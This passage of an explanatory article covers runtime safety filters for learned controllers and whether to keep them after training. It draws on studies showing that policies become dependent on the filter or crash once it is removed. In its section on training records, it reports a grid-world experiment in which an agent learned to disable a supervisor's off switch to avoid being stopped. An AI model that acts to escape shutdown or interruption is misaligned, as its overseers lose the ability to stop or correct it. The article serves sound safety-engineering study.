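# Runtime safety filters for learned controllers: keep them in operation or remove them after training

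## What is a runtime safety filter, and what can be done with it after training?

A runtime safety filter is a part of a control system that checks each action a controller proposes while the machine is running and replaces the action if it could lead to harm. The controller may be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers have built such filters for aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft, walking robots and manipulator arms. The wider practice of keeping a system safe by monitoring and correcting an untrusted controller in operation is called *runtime assurance*. If a learned controller was trained with a filter in place, the developer can keep the filter after training, remove it, or replace it with a different one.

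Most of these learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step, the program observes the machine and its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. Training consists of many *episodes*, each an attempt at the task that runs until success, failure or a time limit. The learning algorithm periodically adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

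A controller that learns by trial and error can cause harm while it learns. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or nearby equipment, or injure people, while learning to place objects. Developers therefore do most training in simulation and then transfer the policy to the real machine, where it may perform worse than it did in the simulator. A filter can help both in simulation and on the real machine.

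*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines the filter as a mapping from the machine's current state and the controller's proposed action to the *executed action*, which is the action that reaches the machine. The mapping must keep the machine safe and, as far as safety allows, keep the executed action close to the proposed one. An *intervention* is a time step at which the filter changes the proposed action. This definition does not refer to the controller's inner workings, so the safety argument covers any controller, including one that changes every few minutes during training.

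### The safe set

The designer of a filter first specifies the states that the machine must never enter, such as contact with a wall or less than 30 metres between two aircraft. The filter must then keep the machine within the *safe set*, the smaller region of permitted states from which some control action can always keep it out of the forbidden ones. Blocking only the final step into a forbidden state is not enough, because by then the machine may be unable to avoid it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash.

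For a car that drives straight at a wall, the safe set takes one line of arithmetic. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and u the acceleration, which the engine and brakes confine to the range from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). At full braking the car needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. It is in the safe set when that distance is no greater than d, or in other words when h ≥ 0, where

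h = 2d − v².

The value of h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary, and negative where a crash is inevitable. The safe set depends on what the machine can do as well as on where the wall is, so weaker brakes would shrink it. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the largest safe set for a car model with five state variables on a race track, and found that it too shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed increases. The calculation is seldom as easy for real machines as it is for the wall. There is no general formula for h, and Wang and colleagues consider finding h much harder than building a controller from it.

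### Three filter designs

A filter needs a *monitor*, which checks the proposed action, and a rule for what the machine does when the action fails that check. Filter designs differ in both the monitor and the rule.

**The Simplex switch.** The *Simplex architecture* pairs the untrusted controller with a *fallback controller*, a simple one that engineers have verified in advance, and decision logic gives control to one or the other. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, each time step runs as follows:

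1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates, from a model of the machine, the state that the action would lead to one step later.
3. If that state lies in the safe set, the action goes through unchanged.
4. If it does not, the machine receives the fallback controller's action instead.

The proof of safety is by induction. The machine starts in the safe set, each accepted action leads to another state in the set, and the designer has chosen the set so that the fallback controller always keeps the machine inside it. Suppose the car is at distance 4 with speed 2, the time step is a tenth of a second, and the policy commands full throttle at every step. The switch allows the first four steps of acceleration and replaces the fifth with full braking.

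The switch between controllers is abrupt, and if the policy keeps heading for the boundary, control may jump back and forth between the two. This effect, called chatter, wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. Some designs are *latched* to prevent it, meaning that the fallback controller, once active, stays active until a separate release condition holds.

**The barrier filter.** A *barrier filter* corrects the proposal where the switch would discard it. It uses a function h like the one for the car and limits how fast h may fall:

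dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. If some available action satisfies the condition at every state in the set, h is a *control barrier function*. At each time step the filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

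minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

When the proposed action already meets the condition, the solution is that action. For many machines the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control.

For the car, dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition limits the acceleration to u ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1. At distance 4 and speed 2 the limit is 0, so the barrier filter changes full throttle to constant speed, while the Simplex switch would still allow full throttle. At the same speed, the limit is −0.5, or half braking, at distance 3, and full braking at distance 2. A steeper α makes the filter correct closer to the boundary and more sharply.

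Wang and colleagues describe the barrier filter's result as smooth and minimally invasive. They say the switch is less restrictive in principle but produces erratic motion. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) is more critical of the barrier filter and groups it with the switch because both use binary logic to decide when to intervene.

In the forms just described, the switch and the barrier filter both need a safe set computed beforehand, which may be intractable for a machine with many state variables. A **predictive filter** instead checks safety at run time by simulation. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states in which the machine can clearly remain safely, such as standing still for a ground vehicle, a loiter circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. At each step, the filter calculates where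 the proposed action would lead and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It accepts the action only if the simulated path avoids every forbidden state and ends in the small set. Otherwise, the machine begins the backup manoeuvre that the filter already found to be safe at the previous step.

How much freedom the policy has depends on how good the backup manoeuvre is. If the car's backup manoeuvre is full braking, the predictive filter permits about as much as the Simplex switch does. If it is braking at half strength, the car needs a distance of v² to stop. At distance 4 and speed 2, the car is then already on the boundary, so the filter rejects any acceleration.

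Hobbs and colleagues class this design as a Simplex switch with an implicit safe set. Wang and colleagues also use the term "implicit certificates", which they extend to filters that search for a backup plan by optimisation at every step. How a filter identifies the safe set is independent of how it intervenes. It can compute the set in advance or identify it by simulation, and it can switch to a backup controller or make the smallest correction needed. Hamilton and colleagues test all four combinations.

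The best-known predictive filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, guards against errors by a human controller. It continually projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, and flies the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To keep the system from acting too early, its designers had asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and settled on a standard under which the system should leave less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

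The proofs behind all three designs apply to a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they no longer hold when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that the filter must finish its calculation before the control deadline, that it needs a fresh estimate of the state, and that a feasible alternative must exist when it rejects a proposal. For a road vehicle, that alternative may be a whole manoeuvre that ends the trip, such as stopping on the shoulder, an example from *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

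### Where the Simplex architecture came from

The Simplex architecture predates the current interest in neural controllers and grew out of a concern about outdated control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, observed that factories and armed forces kept such software because they were afraid to change it. They described a research department that improved a production process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it because the last attempt to modify the code had halted the process, and the line manager didn't want that to happen again.

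The usual protection, several computers that run copies of a program and vote on the output, does not help here. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. They proposed judging a new component by its effect on the plant instead of comparing outputs. The component keeps control as long as the plant stays within its safety limits, and a trusted safety controller is ready to take over if it does not. They demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and Sha and colleagues reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade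 it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the architecture to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

A neural network fits the role of the untrusted new component well because it often performs better than what it replaces, but nobody can fully verify it. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, describes the advanced controller in a Simplex design as one that may incorporate deep neural networks. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, leaves the fallback controller unverified too. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's command and ends somewhere safe. If the sequence passes a check, the advanced controller acts and the system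 stores the sequence as a plan for the next step. If it fails, the machine follows the most recently stored plan. In one of their simulations, 15 F-16 aircraft on collision courses kept 1,500 feet apart, although the fallback controller relied on a neural network that is unsafe by itself.

### The cases to compare

A filter can be present or absent during training and present or absent afterwards, which gives four basic cases. Changing from one filter to another is a fifth.

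| Training | Operation | What the developer has done |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Filter | Kept the filter |
| Filter | No filter | Used the filter as a *training scaffold* and removed it |
| No filter | Filter | Added a filter late, around a policy that never met one |
| No filter | No filter | Relied on the policy alone |
| One filter | Another filter | Loosened, tightened or replaced the filter |

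A claim that a filter "works" may mean that no accident happened in training, that the filtered machine is safe in operation, or that the policy is safe without the filter. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. Hamilton and colleagues distinguished between these meanings by training 880 policies, some with a filter and some without, and testing each finished policy 100 times on its task, in settings with the filter on and with it off. These combinations of training and testing cover the first four rows of the table.

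The fifth can arise without anyone deciding on it, because some filters change during operation. In the design of Maderbacher and colleagues, the switch starts with a cautious safe set and enlarges it as the system runs. When the advanced controller proposes an action that leads outside the known set, the fallback controller takes over, and the system tries to prove that the new states are safe. If the proof succeeds, the switch no longer intervenes there.

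### Why keep a filter, and why remove it

Developers keep filters chiefly because the guarantee does not depend on the policy. They can retrain, enlarge or replace the policy without verifying the filter again, and Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying safety gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that verification techniques have historically trailed new control methods by years or decades, and that a filter lets engineers use an advanced controller sooner and offers a shorter path to certification. Hobbs and colleagues caution that they intend the filter to raise confidence in a system, not to replace the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

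One reason to remove a filter is to improve performance. A provable safe set is often smaller than the true one, and Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the switch then hands over to the fallback controller far more often than it needs to. A filter also takes computing time, which is scarce on a small aircraft or a spacecraft, and it raises false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. Some filters are also easier to run in training, where a simulator gives the exact state, than in the field, where sensors have to estimate it. In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected engineers to reduce some of the runtime safety measures around a new component as its risk declined. A good service record is some evidence that a conventional component's risk has declined. But a policy that learned behind a filter may owe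 its good record to the filter and be safe or successful only while the filter is running, which is called *dependence*.

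## What does a policy learn when a filter corrects its actions?

When a filter replaces an action, the replacement produces the next state and reward, but the learning algorithm usually attributes them to the action the policy proposed. The policy therefore learns to control the machine as if the filter were part of it, like a car whose brakes come on by themselves near walls.

### The filtered environment

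Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes action a in state s. Without a filter, action a earns a reward r(s, a), and the next state follows a probability distribution P(· | s, a). The *filtered environment* is the same machine with both quantities computed from the executed action:

P_φ(· | s, a) = P(· | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Many researchers have assumed that learning in such an environment must cost performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not if the filter is good enough. Their theorem requires a *perfect filter*, which meets two conditions at every state in the safe set:

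1. Whatever a is, φ(s, a) is a safe action.
2. If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

An action is safe if the machine is certain to be in the safe set afterward. The safe set here is the largest one that exists. A policy's *return* is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns the same return as the best policy that never enters a forbidden state. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, but the theorem also shows that if a policy's return is within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together earn a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

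The proof has two steps. The first compares the best returns attainable in the two settings. Let V(s) be the best return from state s in the filtered environment. It satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows P(· | s, φ(s, a)).

As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. Condition 1 excludes any others, and condition 2 ensures that the policy can obtain each safe action by proposing it. The equation is therefore the same as

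V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows P(· | s, a),

and this is the equation for the best safe policy. Because γ is less than 1 and the rewards are bounded, it has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal.

The second step is to compare the policy in the filtered environment with the same policy running through the filter on the real machine. The executed actions are the same in both settings, so the policy passes through the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same return. A policy that is optimal in one setting is therefore optimal in the other.

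Besides a perfect filter, the theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Real filters usually fail condition 2, as the barrier filter did when it ruled out full throttle at a point where it was still safe. If a filter is safe but overcautious, the proof still works when the permitted actions replace the safe ones. The policy then matches the best policy that the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe one. A latched switch fails in another way, because its output depends on whether the fallback controller is already active. The theorem applies to it only if the state includes whether the fallback is active.

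Oh and colleagues also show that the machine stays safe throughout training, and that an algorithm proven to converge still does so in the filtered environment, provided its other requirements, such as trying enough actions in enough states, still hold there. They leave open how fast it converges. They advise deploying the policy with the filter it trained with, because the theorem applies to the two together.

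### Why an optimal policy may propose disastrous actions

Suppose two policies differ only in states where the filter replaces both proposed actions with the same action. The filtered environment then gives them the same rewards and next states, so they earn the same return. If one is optimal, the other is too, even if the actions it proposes are dangerous.

For example, a car is 20 metres from a wall and heading straight for it at 10 metres per second, its top speed. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, or 10 metres from top speed. The reward is −1 for every tenth of a second until the car is within 1 metre of the wall, so a faster approach gets a higher total reward. The filter applies full braking when the distance to the wall falls to the stopping distance, and otherwise leaves the policy's commands unchanged. Policy A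 always commands full speed, while Policy B commands full speed until the car is within 10 metres of the wall and full braking from then on.

With the filter on, the two policies produce the same trip. The car covers the first 10 metres in one second. It then has 9 metres to go under full braking, which takes the time t that solves 10t − 2.5t² = 9, or about 1.4 seconds. Without the filter, the trips differ:

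| Policy | Filter | Time to the 1-metre mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | 2.4 s | Stops in time |
| B | On | 2.4 s | Stops in time |
| A | Off | 1.9 s | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
| B | Off | 2.4 s | Stops in time |

Policy A depends on the filter and policy B does not, but measuring return in the filtered environment cannot distinguish them. Without the filter, A reaches the 1-metre mark half a second sooner, so its score improves just before it crashes. A crash penalty would not have helped, because the filtered car never crashes and so would never incur it. Hamilton and colleagues left penalties for safety violations out of their filtered training runs for the same reason.

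Dependence can therefore arise even with a perfect filter and an optimal policy. Since A and B earn the same return, the outcome depends on such things as the network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' finding that, under identical settings, some random seeds produced dependent policies and others did not.

When a filter replaces many unsafe proposals with the same executed action, they all lead to the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. How many proposals share a replacement depends on the filter. A Simplex switch replaces every unsafe proposal in a given state with the same fallback action, so the data contain no information about the differences between them. A barrier filter makes the smallest correction, so when the action has several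 components, such as the thrusts of two rotors, proposals share a replacement only if they lie on the same line perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set. The policy can still learn which way to move along the boundary, but not how far outside it a proposal lies. At a corner of the set, all the proposals in a wedge-shaped region share one replacement.

Aliasing can also reduce performance while the filter stays on. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that follows each action, and then adjust the policy's action to raise that estimate. When the filter replaces several proposed actions with the same one, a correct critic gives them all the same estimate, so the estimates give the policy no direction among them. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated four-rotor drone that must balance at a fixed point. For one state, they trained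 a critic and let a policy take 50 steps toward higher estimates. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With a filter, it settled on an unsafe action, and the filter's replacement for it was not the best action either.

This is consistent with the theorem, which describes optimal policies and not how a particular algorithm searches for them. The region is also exactly flat only if the critic is perfectly accurate. Markgraf and colleagues point out that errors in the critic's estimate may help, since an estimate that slopes where the true return is flat can still change the policy.

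An alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy network, so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same with either approach. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states.

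For algorithms with deterministic policies, the problem is in the filter layer rather than the critic. Moving an unsafe proposal straight towards or away from the boundary does not change the executed action, so that part of the training signal is zero however inaccurate the critic is. In tests, several runs with a filter layer failed to converge on the harder tasks, while runs with the filter in the environment did not have this problem. Adding corrective terms to the training objective solved it. The best corrected version matched or beat the filter-in-environment method with penalties, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. None of this makes the network safe by itself, because a developer who removes the filter layer is left with the same unconstrained proposals.

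### What a penalty on interventions changes

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In theory this works for any positive penalty, however small. A perfect filter leaves its own outputs unchanged, since they are safe:

φ(s, φ(s, a)) = φ(s, a).

For any policy π, there is consequently another policy, π_exec, that directly proposes what the filter would have executed for π. The two pass through the same states and earn the same reward for the task, but π_exec never triggers the filter. If each intervention costs c, and J_c is the return after penalties, then

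J_c(π_exec) − J_c(π) = c × (expected discounted number of interventions under π).

The right-hand side is positive whenever π has any chance of triggering the filter, so such a policy cannot be optimal. The penalty also does not change the best attainable return, because the executed version of an optimal policy incurs no penalty. For the car, with ten time steps per second, policy A triggers the filter 14 times before the 1-metre mark and is penalised by 14c, ignoring the discount, while policy B incurs no penalty.

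The argument applies to any filter that accepts its own outputs, even an overcautious one. A barrier filter meets this condition because it picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, so it leaves an already permitted action unchanged. A Simplex switch meets it if its monitor approves the fallback controller's action when the policy proposes it.

The size of the penalty matters in practice because training finds only approximately optimal policies. In their spacecraft tasks, Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each intervention and gave 1 for a successful docking. The penalty for ten interventions was a hundredth of the docking reward, so a policy can rely on the filter and still be very nearly optimal. In their experiments, the penalty made dependence on the filter less common but did not eliminate it.

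Large penalties can also keep a policy away from the best safe action. During training, most policies add random variation to their actions. When the best safe action lies on the boundary of what the filter permits, as full braking does for the car, some of these variations fall outside the boundary and are penalised. The policy can reduce these penalties by staying away from the boundary, but it then performs the task less well. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties slightly reduced the return in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, using an algorithm that randomises its actions. On a pendulum, larger penalties sometimes reduced the return considerably. Penalties helped in many other cases, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also reports better training performance with a penalty than without one.

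The shape of the penalty matters too. If every intervention costs the same, the critic's estimate is lower for unsafe proposals than for safe ones, but it is still flat among the unsafe ones. A common alternative charges for the size of the correction:

penalty = w ‖a − φ(s, a)‖², with a weight w chosen by the developer.

The estimate then rises towards the permitted actions, so the policy can follow it even from actions far outside the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained with such a penalty often outperformed those trained with a constant penalty or none.

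But the squared penalty is almost zero close to the boundary, where a small error can still cause a crash. Suppose the car's policy learns to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared where it needs 5. With the filter on, the penalty is only 0.01w per step, and the filter supplies the missing braking. With the filter off, the car has 10 metres to stop and hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 4.9 × 10), or about 1.4 metres per second.

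Some methods add the size of the current correction directly to the policy's training loss instead of the reward. Markgraf and colleagues show that this doesn't account for later interventions and can move an unsafe proposal only as far as the boundary of the safe set. A penalty in the reward does account for later interventions and can move the policy further inside. They obtained a similar effect for a filter layer by training a separate critic to predict future penalties. That critic did better than the direct loss in two balancing tasks and in managing a building's energy use, where safety and performance largely agree, but worse in the navigation task.

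However the developer designs the penalty, it constrains the policy only in states that the machine visits in training. A filtered car that starts every episode at 20 metres and top speed always passes the 5-metre mark at about 7 metres per second. If the developer removes the filter and the brakes grip late on a wet day, the car might reach that mark at 9 metres per second. It can no longer avoid the wall, but full braking would reduce the impact speed to 5.6 metres per second, while full throttle would increase it. Policy B happens to brake here. A third policy could accelerate here but match B in every state that occurred in training, and so earn exactly the same return, penalties included. Because the filter kept the car out of such states, the training data contain no examples of them, and the network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

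### Which action goes into the training data

After an intervention, the developer can also choose which action the algorithm learns from. Each record of a time step contains an observation o, an action, a reward r and, in many algorithms, the next observation o′. Hamilton and colleagues compare three ways to record an intervention:

| Method | Record | What the algorithm learns about |
|---|---|---|
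| Proposed action | (o, a, r, o′) | The filtered environment |
| Proposed action with penalty | (o, a, r − c, o′) | The filtered environment, with a charge for interventions |
| Corrected action | (o, φ(s, a), r, o′) | The machine itself, but only for actions the filter allows |

Krasowski and colleagues include a fourth method, which uses both the penalised proposal and the corrected action.

Recording the corrected action seems to fix aliasing, because each record then pairs the executed action with its actual effect, but it can also train the policy to behave as if the filter did not exist. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved this for *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. When Q-learning learns from the executed actions, it converges to the values that are optimal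 without any modification of the actions.

The proof requires training to execute every action in every state infinitely often, but a safety filter blocks some actions. Suppose all the entries in the car's table start at zero. At the 10-metre mark the filter allows only braking, so only the entry for braking changes, and it becomes negative because each further time step gives a reward of −1. The entry for full speed stays at zero because the car never executes that action there. The policy selects the highest entry, so it keeps commanding full speed at that point however long training lasts. The error also spreads to earlier states, since Q-learning estimates the value of a state partly from the highest entry in the next one. If all the entries had started at −100, the policy would have learned to brake, but only because of the starting value. A neural network has no separate entries, and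 it extrapolates its estimates for actions that never occurred.

Even if the car could safely try every action, the safety of the policy it learned would depend on the reward. This car's reward includes no penalty for a crash, so A is the highest-reward policy without a filter.

Simulation could supply the missing records of rejected actions. Hamilton and colleagues suggest, as future work, storing the fallback controller's actual step along with an estimated record for the rejected action, including its probable reward and next state. A filter that already simulates each proposed action can provide this estimate. The policy could then learn the consequences of unsafe actions without executing them.

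Corrected actions cause a further problem for *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from actions drawn from the current policy. These algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. When the filter changes an action, Markgraf and colleagues use an unbiased calculation that combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one. Hamilton and colleagues' corrected-action method uses the executed action for both.

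Training on corrected actions worked badly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. On a pendulum task, the finished policies still triggered the filter in about 28 of 200 time steps and earned an average return of 851, while the other methods led to no interventions and returns of about 988. In two-dimensional spacecraft docking with a Simplex switch, the filter intervened at almost every step and no policy docked, although policies trained on their own proposals succeeded in over 85% of attempts with the same filter on. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the constant corrections near the boundary kept PPO from exploring alternatives. PPO's calculation also assumes that the policy chose the actions itself, and this mismatch may have contributed. Soft Actor-Critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by another controller, did as well on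 the pendulum with corrected actions as with the other methods, and its finished policies almost never triggered the filter.

Whether training records the intended or the executed action also affects whether a policy learns to work around interventions. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first took a detour to press a button that disabled the off switch. An agent trained by Q-learning on executed actions ignored the button. An agent trained by an evolutionary algorithm, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned to press it. Ignoring modifications was a disadvantage in a second grid, where the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, and the evolutionary agent avoided it. Langlois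 and Everitt note that the Q-learning agent would have avoided it too if the records had contained its intended moves, because the randomness would then have counted as part of the environment.

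## What happens when the filter is removed?

In theory, a policy trained with a filter may behave just as well without it or may crash on its first attempt. The direct test is to run the same trained policy on the same task with the filter on and then off.

### A test of 880 policies

Hamilton and colleagues made this comparison on three simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms (PPO and Soft Actor-Critic) and five training methods. Three of the methods used a filter and recorded either the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or the corrected action. The other two used no filter, and one of them penalized each safety violation. The researchers trained each combination with ten random seeds and tested each policy 100 times, so every average below covers 1,000 tests.

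In the pendulum task, the policy must keep a rod within 1 radian of upright for 200 time steps. In the two docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A faster arrival counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. For docking, Hamilton and colleagues tried the Simplex switch and the barrier filter, each with an explicit (precomputed) or implicit (simulated) safe set. For the pendulum, they used only the Simplex switch with an implicit safe set.

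With PPO and the implicit switch, the finished policies succeeded this often:

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The finished pendulum policies never triggered the switch, so removing it changed nothing. In 2D docking, the unpenalised policies triggered it in 137 of the average flight's 483 steps. Without it, they flew in much faster. The average flight lasted 176 steps, 148 of them over the speed limit, and two thirds of flights failed to dock. The penalised policies still triggered the switch 108 times per flight, for a total penalty of about a tenth of the docking reward. In 3D docking, the penalised policies triggered the switch only once in 1,000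 flights, and the three-point rise without it is probably due to chance.

A drop in success does not prove that training behind the filter caused the problem. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in policies trained with a filter, but their results include a counterexample. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked in 73% of 2D tests with the implicit switch on and 27% with it off, because the switch slows down any policy that flies too fast. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing policies that all fly without a filter. Among those trained without a penalty, policies trained behind the switch did no worse (34%) than policies trained with no filter (27%), but among those trained with a penalty, they did far worse (46% against 93%).

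### Chance, filter type and the size of the penalty

Hamilton and colleagues conclude from the large standard deviations in their results that dependence varies with the random seed. This argument fails for success rates, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the success rate p. It is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.47 for a rate of 34%, whether 34% of the policies always dock or every policy docks 34% of the time.

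Their results contain better evidence that chance affects how well policies perform. Each of the four filter experiments in 2D docking included ten PPO policies trained with no filter and no penalty. These four groups apparently differed only in the filter used for later tests, yet with the filter off they docked in 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of flights. Random starting positions would explain only one or two percentage points of that spread, so most of it must come from chance differences between training runs. A ten-point difference between two groups of ten policies is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better.

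The differences between filter types are larger than that, at least in how often the policies broke the speed limit. For PPO with a penalty, the results were:

| Filter in training | 2D docked, filter on / off | 2D steps over limit, filter off | 3D docked, filter on / off | 3D steps over limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 88% / 89% | 1 | 94% / 93% | 1 |
| Implicit switch | 73% / 46% | 148 | 89% / 92% | 1 |
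| Explicit barrier filter | 93% / 80% | 153 | 89% / 89% | 6 |
| Implicit barrier filter | 95% / 77% | 156 | 3% / 0% | 78 |
| None, violations penalised | – / 68–93% | 1 | – / 79–89% | 1 |

Hamilton and colleagues rank the explicit switch first. They argue that a switch intervenes late, which leaves the policy free to collect varied data, while a barrier filter restricts exploration near the boundary. They also found implicit filters less consistent than explicit ones. Docking rates alone would understate the gap, because the policies trained behind barrier filters docked in nearly 80% of unfiltered 2D flights but spent about 150 steps of each flight over the speed limit.

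The size of the penalty may explain part of this ranking. The scoring deducts at least 0.1 for every step over the speed limit, a hundred times the deduction for an intervention. With the explicit switch on, unpenalised 2D policies scored −22.5 on average, about what they would score if they were over the limit at each of their 242 interventions. The switch apparently let the spacecraft go slightly over the limit. If the penalised training runs also included the deduction for speeding, as the list of rewards suggests, then relying on the explicit switch reduced the reward much more than relying on the implicit one, which kept the spacecraft within the limit in 2D.

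The same difference in penalties complicates the study's main conclusion, that training with a penalty and no filter works best. Hamilton and colleagues judged each method first by how its policies performed without a filter, then by how quickly they learned. Penalised training without a filter was consistently among the best. Training with a filter and a penalty often did better with PPO but worse with Soft Actor-Critic. A policy trained without a filter has the advantage of experiencing violations and the penalties for them. But it also received a penalty of at least 0.1 for each violation, while a policy whose filter kept it within the limit received 0.001 for each intervention. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. The right weight may also depend on the task, as Markgraf and colleagues found with their penalty critic. Every weight they tried reduced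 interventions on the pendulum, only the higher ones did so for the four-rotor drone, and a low one worked best for navigation around obstacles.

Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was less common with Soft Actor-Critic. This is hard to judge from docking rates, because these policies almost never docked under any configuration, so removing the filter could barely lower their success rate. Their speeds, however, suggest some dependence. In unfiltered 2D flights, policies trained with a filter and a penalty spent between 59 and 341 steps over the speed limit, depending on the filter, compared with 10 to 18 for those trained with a penalty alone.

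### CBF-RL: separating the filter from the reward

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with a barrier filter and a safety reward, then removes the filter. It used a much stronger penalty and tested the penalty's effect separately from the filter's.

The filter treats the robot as a point whose velocity v the policy sets directly. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, a the direction in which h grows fastest, and b = −αh, where α is a positive constant. The barrier condition is a·v ≥ b. Since there is only one condition, the filter needs no optimisation routine. When the proposed velocity violates the condition, the executed velocity is

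v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a / ‖a‖².

Suppose α is 2 per second and the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, so it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the obstacle and 1 metre per second sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The formula takes little enough computation to apply to thousands of simulated robots at once. The barrier condition assumes continuous time, while a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in h goes to zero as Δt does.

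The safety reward is

r_safe = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

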